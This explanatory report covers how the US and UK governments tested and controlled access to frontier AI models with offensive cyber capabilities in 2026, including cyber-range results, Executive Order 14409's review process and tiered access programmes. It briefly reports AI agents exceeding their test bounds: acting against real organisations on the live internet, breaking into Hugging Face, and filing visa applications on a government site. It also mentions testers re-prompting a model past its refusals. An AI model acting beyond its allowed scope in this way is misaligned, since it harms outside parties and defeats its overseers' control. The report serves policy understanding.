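# Governments and access to AI models with advanced cyber capabilities

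## What the models can do and which officials are involved

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The cases below mostly concern two American developers, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes the GPT models). In 2026 some of their models became able to break into simulated company networks without human help, and governments began to treat access to them as a national security issue. An access decision sets who may use a model, which version they get and on what conditions. Developers make some of these decisions alone and others under pressure from officials or under legal orders.

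### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something the owner did not permit. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name but never checks the name's length. A longer name overflows into neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the instruction the program will run next. Someone can choose the extra characters to overwrite that address and make the machine run their own instructions. An input that does this is called an exploit. The software maker's fix, in this case a length check, is called a patch. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not yet know about.

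A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then exploit it on machines that haven't been patched.

Defenders and attackers do much the same work up to the last step. Both search the code for a flaw and test whether they can reach it from outside, and defenders often write a working exploit to prove the flaw is real. The defender then reports the flaw to the software's maker, while the attacker uses the exploit. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices, including a memory flaw in a common database system. Irregular is disclosing the flaws to the makers. An attacker with the same results could have broken into systems whose owners had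 no patch to install.

The dual-use problem is that defenders and intruders may type the same words when they ask a model for help. Safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests) have to separate the two groups, and tightening them to stop intruders also turns away defenders.

### What the British tests measured

The most detailed public measurements of models' cyber capabilities come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that often tests models before their release. It uses two main kinds of cyber test. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must exploit one weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must chain many steps together.

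UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers the Anthropic model announced on 7 April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. UK AISI also ran a harder test on a cyber range named "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

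A month later, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later saved state of the same model) finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts; the earlier checkpoint had never completed that range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. Mythos improved without a new product name, so an official who clears or restricts "Mythos Preview" based on one test may soon be dealing with a stronger model with the same name.

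UK AISI also estimates how quickly the models are improving. It tracks the length of the tasks that the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The upper end of the estimate is weak because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and for most tasks the human times are experts' estimates rather than measurements.

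The designers of "The Last Ones" planted weaknesses in it. UK AISI wanted its next ranges to be more like a well-run company's network, and spent five months on one called Zero Energy, which had no planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped to review the design. The network had separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on each machine. The model started without login credentials for the network and had to obtain the stored password hash of the research domain's chief administrator, which would give it control of the Windows machines in that domain.

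UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with one further run lost to an infrastructure fault. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The models also built and repaired their own tools and ran experiments to test their guesses, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

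### What the tests leave out

None of these ranges had a security team watching the network or responding to the intrusion. "The Last Ones" also had no defensive software, so the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. Zero Energy did have automated protection. UK AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that guards stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on the fictional company's own machines, whereas most organisations today rely on cloud services.

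An error in a router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they never had to break through its outer layer. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence of what these models can do once inside, but much weaker evidence that they can get in. UK AISI plans to run separate tests that start inside and outside the network.

Other omissions suggest that the tests understate the models' abilities. UK AISI gave the models no human guide, and it expects that larger budgets or better supporting software would improve the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes it as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warns against reading the tests as proof that AI can reliably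 compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and Help Net Security reports his view that the newest models could "perhaps likely" compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

There is less evidence from real attacks. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the agency's view that the attackers in recent cases exploited familiar kinds of weakness and gained no ability that ordinary criminals lacked, but worked faster, more persistently and more cheaply.

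UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what the models could do for someone who had bypassed those safeguards, rather than for an ordinary customer.

Testing can itself be dangerous. On 28 July UK AISI found that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring introduced before most testing resumed around 1 October. Governments need a safe test environment if they want to review models before release, and UK AISI, one of the leading testers, was not fully satisfied with its own for about two months.

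### Why access is the point of control

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers. The weights of a closed model stay on computers that the developer controls. Customers send requests and receive answers over the internet, and the developer can inspect these exchanges, refuse requests, close a customer's account or withdraw the model from everyone. It can also offer different versions to different people. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes a stricter limit on cyber help for accounts that the company judges to be higher risk. It also reports that, in the company's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to answer despite its safeguards), compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

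The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download, alter and run them. This lets a hospital or ministry keep its data on its own machines, and no supplier can later change or withdraw the model. But the developer cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of UK AISI's tasks, the testers repeated the requests until it complied.

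How much time governments gain by controlling closed models depends on how far open-weight models lag behind them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares V4-Pro and another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, with older closed models. The open models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months before them, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. They were also cheaper to run. A long cyber-range attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Haigh infers from a similar lag that open models comparable to Astra will probably arrive during 2027.

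This inference may be wrong, because the closed models in the comparison date from February 2026 or earlier, and UK AISI says the result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the later jumps. Still, restricting a closed model seems more likely to give defenders a head start of some months than to block access to its capabilities permanently. How much this helps depends on how many defenders have the model and what they do in that time.

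### The officials

No single American body decides on access. The White House has tried to coordinate the work through a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" has been the administration's official term for AI since late September). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group, and its vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is also a member (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

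The choice of chair fits a national security framing, which treats an issue mainly as a matter of protecting the state from adversaries and so changes who makes decisions and how openly. Clayton, however, has pointed to financial regulators as models for managing risk. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says the Force is considering requiring developers to report incidents. For now, its task is to send the president recommendations within 120 days. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that it lacks a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

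The agencies and departments in the table hold the standing powers. Some overlap because the NSA is part of the Pentagon and CAISI is part of Commerce.

| Body | What it wants from a developer | What power it holds |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Knowledge of what a model can do for spies and against classified systems | Sets security rules for classified systems; collects foreign signals intelligence |
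| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Early warning of flaws, and help for those who run infrastructure | Can order civilian federal agencies to patch; mostly advises private firms |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models to test before release | Tests by agreement; cannot itself forbid a release |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) | Cooperation with White House cyber policy | Advises the president and coordinates agencies; does not license models |
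| Commerce Department | Compliance with export controls, the legal limits on supply to foreign countries or persons | Can require a licence for an export, including some releases to foreigners inside the US |
| Treasury Department | Protection of banks and markets from attack | Sanctions; influence over the financial sector |
| Pentagon | Models for military use, on terms it accepts | Contracts; a supply-chain risk designation, which bars a company's products from defence work |
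| UK AISI | Early access, including versions without safeguards | Expertise and publication; depends on developers' consent |

Executive Order 14409 adds a classified threshold of cyber capability, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

In mid-October, CISA, the NSA and NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, jointly published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI models. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security executive complains that the guidance addresses the laboratories but neglects the outside organisations whose systems their agents enter.

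### Main events, April to December 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, along with Project Glasswing, a scheme for early defensive use.
- April: UK AISI reported the first complete solution of "The Last Ones".
- 13 May: UK AISI published the stronger results for the newer Mythos checkpoint.
- June: The US government issued an export control order affecting access to frontier AI.
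- 28 July: UK AISI discovered that its test agents had acted on the live internet.
- September: OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra.
- Late September: AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.
- 1 October: UK AISI announced that it was resuming most of its testing.
- 4 October: President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force.
- Mid-October: NIST, the NSA and CISA published their incident guidance.
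- 10–13 November: UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched later that month.
- 27 November: Britain's Department for Work and Pensions announced disruption that it later attributed to a cyberattack.
- 30 November: Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled that attack, and called for international safeguards.
- 1 December: UK AISI published the Zero Energy results.

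## The classified threshold and the voluntary review before release

American officials have two ways to test a frontier model before its developer releases it. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has agreements with individual developers, the oldest dating from 2024. Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026, set up a separate process in which the director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Both are voluntary for developers, and neither gives officials a new power to block a release.

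### CAISI's testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the renegotiated agreements "updated MOUs", or memoranda of understanding, which usually state the parties' intentions and are less binding than a contract. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concludes that every major American frontier laboratory now takes part, although Meta is not among the five.

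CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI also tests models after release, so the total doesn't show how many it tested beforehand. Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* reports that officials did not name the models or disclose what the companies had negotiated. OpenAI, however, confirmed that it gave the government GPT-5.5 for national security testing before the public launch.

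The tests cover cyber capabilities as well as biological and chemical weapons risks. Developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards, as they do for UK AISI. Staff from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists that CAISI convenes. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

*US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that TRAINS has not disclosed which benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method) it will use. The best public guide to CAISI's methods is its comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models. CAISI combined nine public benchmarks, covering cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning, with an internal one called PortBench, in which the model rewrites command-line tools in a different programming language. CAISI needed no agreement to test V4 Pro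 because anyone can download it.

Outsiders may see fewer such comparisons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that after Trump signed the order, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo also describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

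### From a Pentagon testing plan to a voluntary order

In early May the White House was considering a different plan, which would have required the Pentagon to test the safety of models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). ONCD, the White House cyber office, had just held two meetings about models such as Mythos Preview, one with technology and security companies and one with trade groups.

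On 19 May ONCD briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and other developers on a draft order. The draft proposed a voluntary framework that would give intelligence and other agencies a role in reviewing models before release, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). Reuters, citing The Information, added that Trump might sign within two days, but he signed two weeks after the briefing.

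The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the draft. The shorter window helps developers of closed models keep their lead over open-weight ones, which UK AISI measures at only four to seven months on cyber tasks. A 90-day wait could use up much of that lead. The shorter window also fits the order's opening section, in which Trump refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

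Whether reviewers need more than thirty days depends on what they have to do. Thirty days is enough to repeat an existing test many times, since even a successful run on UK AISI's Zero Energy range typically took less than two days. But UK AISI spent five months building that range. If a new model solves every test the government already has, a month is probably too short to build a harder one. A month also leaves a developer little time to fix any weakness the reviewers find.

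### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the new process. Trump assigned the work to the Treasury secretary, the Pentagon (through the director of the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through the director of CISA). They had to consult White House advisers and the Commerce Department (through the director of NIST). The order does not mention CAISI, though the Commerce Department had already made it the industry's main contact for testing.

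Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop and maintain a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn its model's result without learning how the agencies reached it. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered, though CAISI might still test it under its own agreements.

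Classifying the benchmark makes it harder for developers to train their models on it. When a model has been trained on a published test, deliberately or by accident, its score overstates what it can do on new problems. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with CAISI, makes this argument for unpublished government benchmarks in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A public cyber benchmark might also show adversaries which techniques American officials worry about most. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objects to the secrecy around the wider framework but accepts that officials may have good reasons to classify the benchmark.

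Because the threshold is classified, developers may be unable to tell in advance whether a model will cross it, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out. The public also gets no chance to comment on the criteria, as it normally would when a federal agency sets a standard. If two companies have similar models and officials designate only one, outsiders cannot check whether the test or the officials' judgment explains the difference.

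Section 3(a) of the order gives the determination to the director of the NSA, who must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director sets the general threshold, designates each model, or does both. Ropes & Gray take the director to have the final say on which models are covered, and whoever sets the threshold largely decides that anyway.

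The Commerce Department is not on the list for this consultation. One argument for this arrangement is that the NSA has more experience of real intrusions than a standards institute does. But the NSA is also an intelligence agency with its own interest in what the models can do. Ropes & Gray warn that foreign developers in particular may face objections at home if they give the NSA an unreleased model.

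Under Section 3(b)(i), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. The text does not require developers to ask.

Under section 3(b)(ii), a developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. This period comes before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". A trusted partner is an organisation that gets a model early, usually to defend its own systems, and the word "other" suggests that the government counts as one too. The public launch comes later, and the order lets the developer choose the date. Press reports often describe the period instead as a 30-day review before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, refers to access "for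 up to 30 days before release".

The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer ten days, or none, and still comply with the order. The developer does not have to wait for the reviewers to reach a conclusion either, because the period depends on when it plans to supply the partners.

Under section 3(b)(iii), developers and officials work together to select the organisations that receive early access. The stated aims are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.

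Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. Section 3 therefore provides no way to stop the release of a model the NSA director has designated, even if the testers are concerned by what they find.

### An example with dates

Suppose a developer wants to supply a new model to trusted partners on 18 March 2027 and to the public on 29 April.

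| Date | Step | Basis in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer asks officials whether the unfinished model is likely to be covered | 3(b)(i) |
| 29 January | After classified tests, the NSA director finds that the model exceeds the threshold | 3(a) |
| 16 February | Government testers receive access, 30 days before the planned partner release | 3(b)(ii) |
| By mid-March | The developer and officials agree on a list of partners | 3(b)(iii) |
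| 18 March | Banks, software makers and other partners receive the model and start looking for flaws in their own systems | 3(b)(iii) |
| 29 April | The developer launches the model publicly | Developer's decision |

The government gets the model 72 days before the public does. It gets access first so that officials can examine the model before the developer releases it to anyone else. The common account counts the 30 days back from the public launch, but government access would then start on 30 March, 12 days after the partners had received the model.

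The January tests don't seem to count towards the 30 days, because that limit applies to access to models already covered. The government could therefore work with a model for more than 30 days in total.

If the testers find on 10 March that the model's safeguards are easy to bypass, they can tell the developer and ask for a delay. The developer can fix the problem, postpone the release, give partners a more restricted version or go ahead as planned. If the developer instead keeps training the model after February, the version that reaches the public in April might be stronger than the one the government tested, as happened when UK AISI tested successive checkpoints of Mythos Preview. The order has no rule on when a changed model needs another review.

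### What is known of the framework

On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline. The administration has not published it, which has led to a public records lawsuit and criticism from Congress. The description below therefore comes mostly from unnamed people who attended briefings or heard about them.

White House staff presented the framework to companies on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia as attendees, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft. One of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were present when the framework itself was discussed. Nolan reports that the companies that attended agreed to the arrangement.

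News reports conflict on whether the companies already knew what was in the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft before the deadline. Semafor reported on the day of the meeting that those three companies and Meta had yet to see details of the framework. Both accounts could be true if the companies had commented on a draft but had not seen the finished version. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in September, supports this reading. It reported that industry had returned a marked-up draft, and that officials then showed the final document in early August without letting anyone scan or photograph it. Companies have since had to work largely from memory.

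Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the evening of the briefing, gives the most detailed account of the framework's contents. According to several sources, a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies take part in each review. The reviewers keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it, and the framework limits employees' access during the 30 days.

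Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, but the reported wording could also refer to government employees, in which case the rule would only protect the developer's secrets. If Nolan is right, the framework goes further than the order, because it would restrict a company's internal use of its unreleased model as well as the model's release to others. Internal use can be dangerous, as it was in July, when OpenAI's agents, running on an unreleased model and others, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation.

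Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. This makes the government more likely to test the version that people will use, but it also leaves less time for changes and could shorten the period in which only trusted partners have the model.

### Open-weight models and the moving definition

The framework's reported definition of "covered frontier model" differs from the order's. Section 3(a) of the order ties the term to a threshold of cyber capability and does not distinguish between closed and open weights. The framework excludes open-weight models and includes a passage ruling out any reading that would restrict them after release. Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026) that officials told the companies such models might be included later.

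One defence of excluding open-weight models is that a voluntary American scheme could do little about the ones that worry Washington most. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says that the scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese models. Moonshot and Alibaba have little reason to send their models to the NSA. The exclusion also spares American developers such as Nvidia a process that their Chinese competitors would ignore.

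If an American company planned to release an open-weight model above the NSA's threshold, the framework would give it no route to a review, although a closed model of the same strength would qualify. Review before release matters more for open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights. Nolan reports that some open-weight developers also see a commercial problem, because customers may prefer closed models that they regard as "government-approved".

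"State of the art" is also a relative standard. A model that leads the field in August may be ordinary by the following spring, although it can still break into the same networks. If officials apply the phrase literally, they will review the first model to reach a given level of danger but may skip later models that are just as dangerous. The order's threshold would cover all of them, provided that the NSA director didn't raise it as models improved. The published accounts don't explain how the two tests relate to each other.

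Axios's sources said in September, a month after the briefing, that companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would review the models or how to define a covered model. One source said officials were in effect relying on companies to recognise a new frontier model when they built one. This might work for a few large developers in regular contact with the White House, but it gives poor guidance to a company approaching the threshold for the first time.

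The public record also doesn't show which models have been through the framework. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.5 was tested, but that testing took place before Trump signed the order. Without a list of reviewed models, outsiders can't tell whether the new process has changed any release.

### Developments from September to December

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government then released 132 pages of records in response to the lawsuit, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says these revealed the framework only "very partly".

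In the autumn the administration also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with its new term for AI. The center has continued to develop tests with outside companies. Its first benchmark with Scale AI, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models and found that most answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

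The White House Accord, which AI companies signed in late September, covers how they supervise their own models. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates for it. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. It must also announce a process to keep its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

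These commitments fill part of a gap in the August framework. A review shortly before release can't prevent an accident months earlier, during training or testing, and the framework contained no process for publicly reporting such incidents. But the auditor, whom the company chooses and pays, examines whether the company controls its models, not what someone else could do with them, which is what the NSA's benchmark measures.

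More changes may follow around 1 February 2027, when the Super Intelligence Force's recommendations are due. Clayton hasn't announced a plan to make the pre-release review compulsory.

### How voluntary is the review?

A developer that skips the review does not violate the order and faces no penalty under it. But section 3(c) only prevents officials from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power. Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies hold under other laws, so the Commerce Department can still require export licences. In June, the government used an export control order to affect access to frontier AI. Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that felt coerced would need another legal basis for a lawsuit.

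The reviewers also belong to departments that have other business with the same companies. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which buys AI models, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which controls exports. Developers can take this into account without any official threatening them. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as evidence that the government will pressure AI companies to get what it wants.

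Clayton gave an example of informal authority in October. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. MeriTalk reported that Clayton said officials immediately told the company to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. He did not present this as a request Anthropic could decline, though many people would think the demand reasonable.

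Participation can also become expected without any action by officials. Ropes & Gray observe that a voluntary scheme tends to become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect of a responsible company, when most of an industry joins it. If an unreviewed model then contributed to a serious attack, its developer would have to explain why it skipped a review that its competitors went through. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, already calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

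Thierer's description goes beyond the evidence, because a licensing authority can refuse permission and the published accounts of the framework describe no such refusal. Government pressure in 2026 also cannot explain all of the cooperation, since Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to testing in 2024, under a different administration. Anthropic welcomed the order as an important step. On the day Trump signed it, OpenAI called for further measures, including independent audits and compulsory testing by CAISI of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder suspects a commercial motive as well as a sincere one, because large companies can afford compulsory reviews more easily than their smaller rivals.

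A developer's freedom to refuse therefore depends on what else it needs from Washington. A company that sells to the Pentagon and to customers around the world would take a real risk by declining, even though the review is voluntary, while a company with neither kind of business could decline more safely. The size of the risk will be clearer once a large developer openly refuses a review and then applies for an export licence or bids for a defence contract.

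Smaller companies that officials did not brief must decide whether to opt in to a framework they haven't read, as Semafor pointed out. Many with less advanced systems seem likely to be left out altogether, and they would lose business if customers came to treat a government review as a mark of quality.

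## How officials influence which organisations get early access

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 asks developers and officials to choose trusted partners together, but officials were influencing the choice before President Trump signed the order. In April 2026 the White House objected when Anthropic planned to give Claude Mythos Preview to more organisations. In late June, before the order's framework existed, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Both companies went along, at least for a time.

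### How a developer builds the list

A developer that holds a model back from general release first decides which kinds of organisation need it most, usually those whose software or services many others depend on. It then checks who the candidates are, which systems they have permission to test and how well they protect their accounts. Finally, it sets the terms of access, including which version each organisation gets, which safeguards stay on and which uses it allows.

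Officials can intervene at any of these points. They can suggest sectors, object to particular organisations or to the length of the list, or ask for time to finish their own tests before the list grows. They may also want to use the model themselves, which gives them a stake in how many others are using it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing together with Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, for a total of about 50.

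The partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code for flaws. Anthropic promised to share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens the model produced. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which would cover much of the partners' early use, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

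Some government agencies also had access. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names the NSA as one. DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reports that CISA got full access only in June.

### OpenAI's tiers and Daybreak

OpenAI sorts users into tiers by how much help with hacking its models will give them. In February it started an invitation-only pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, with $10 million in credits for participants, Axios reported. By May the scheme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with requests about an already public flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for it. For an approved defender, the same model wrote one for use in a test environment but refused to run it against a live website.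 GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, would also run it against a live website.

The scheme is now called Daybreak. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes it as more open than Anthropic's approach, though access is still carefully restricted. In August OpenAI divided it into Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for teams that write exploits or stage mock attacks with the system owner's permission.

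Blue approval makes almost no difference for the most sensitive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0 per cent. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, but the gap is so wide that the decision to grant Red access clearly matters most.

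The table shows the tiers as OpenAI described them in November.

| Tier | Who can get it | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Specialised cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with a few individual exceptions | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval |

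OpenAI judges applicants on their identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Individuals must also have a paid plan and a physical security key. A contract or purchase does not guarantee approval. Applicants can see from these criteria what to submit, but OpenAI keeps wide discretion, so a small security firm could meet every stated requirement and still be turned down without knowing why.

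GPT-6 Astra has the tightest limits. When OpenAI announced them on 1 September, it offered the model's advanced cyber features only to a small group of "alpha testers". Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the group included the US government and companies from the trusted access programme that OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI planned to extend these features to Daybreak Blue next. In November it was still working on the change, and Blue users had Astra only with standard safeguards.

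OpenAI attributed the September limits to its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that sets its precautions for dangerous capabilities. Astra was the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI mentioned no government request. Officials may have discussed the limits with the company in private, but based on the public evidence, OpenAI appears to have made the decision itself.

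### The White House objection to a longer Mythos list

Later in April Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had Mythos Preview. Administration officials told the company they opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. An administration official who asked for anonymity separately confirmed the objection to Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard. Anthropic declined to comment.

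The evidence for the two reported reasons differs in strength:

- **Security.** Several unnamed people told the Journal that officials had given the company this reason for their opposition.
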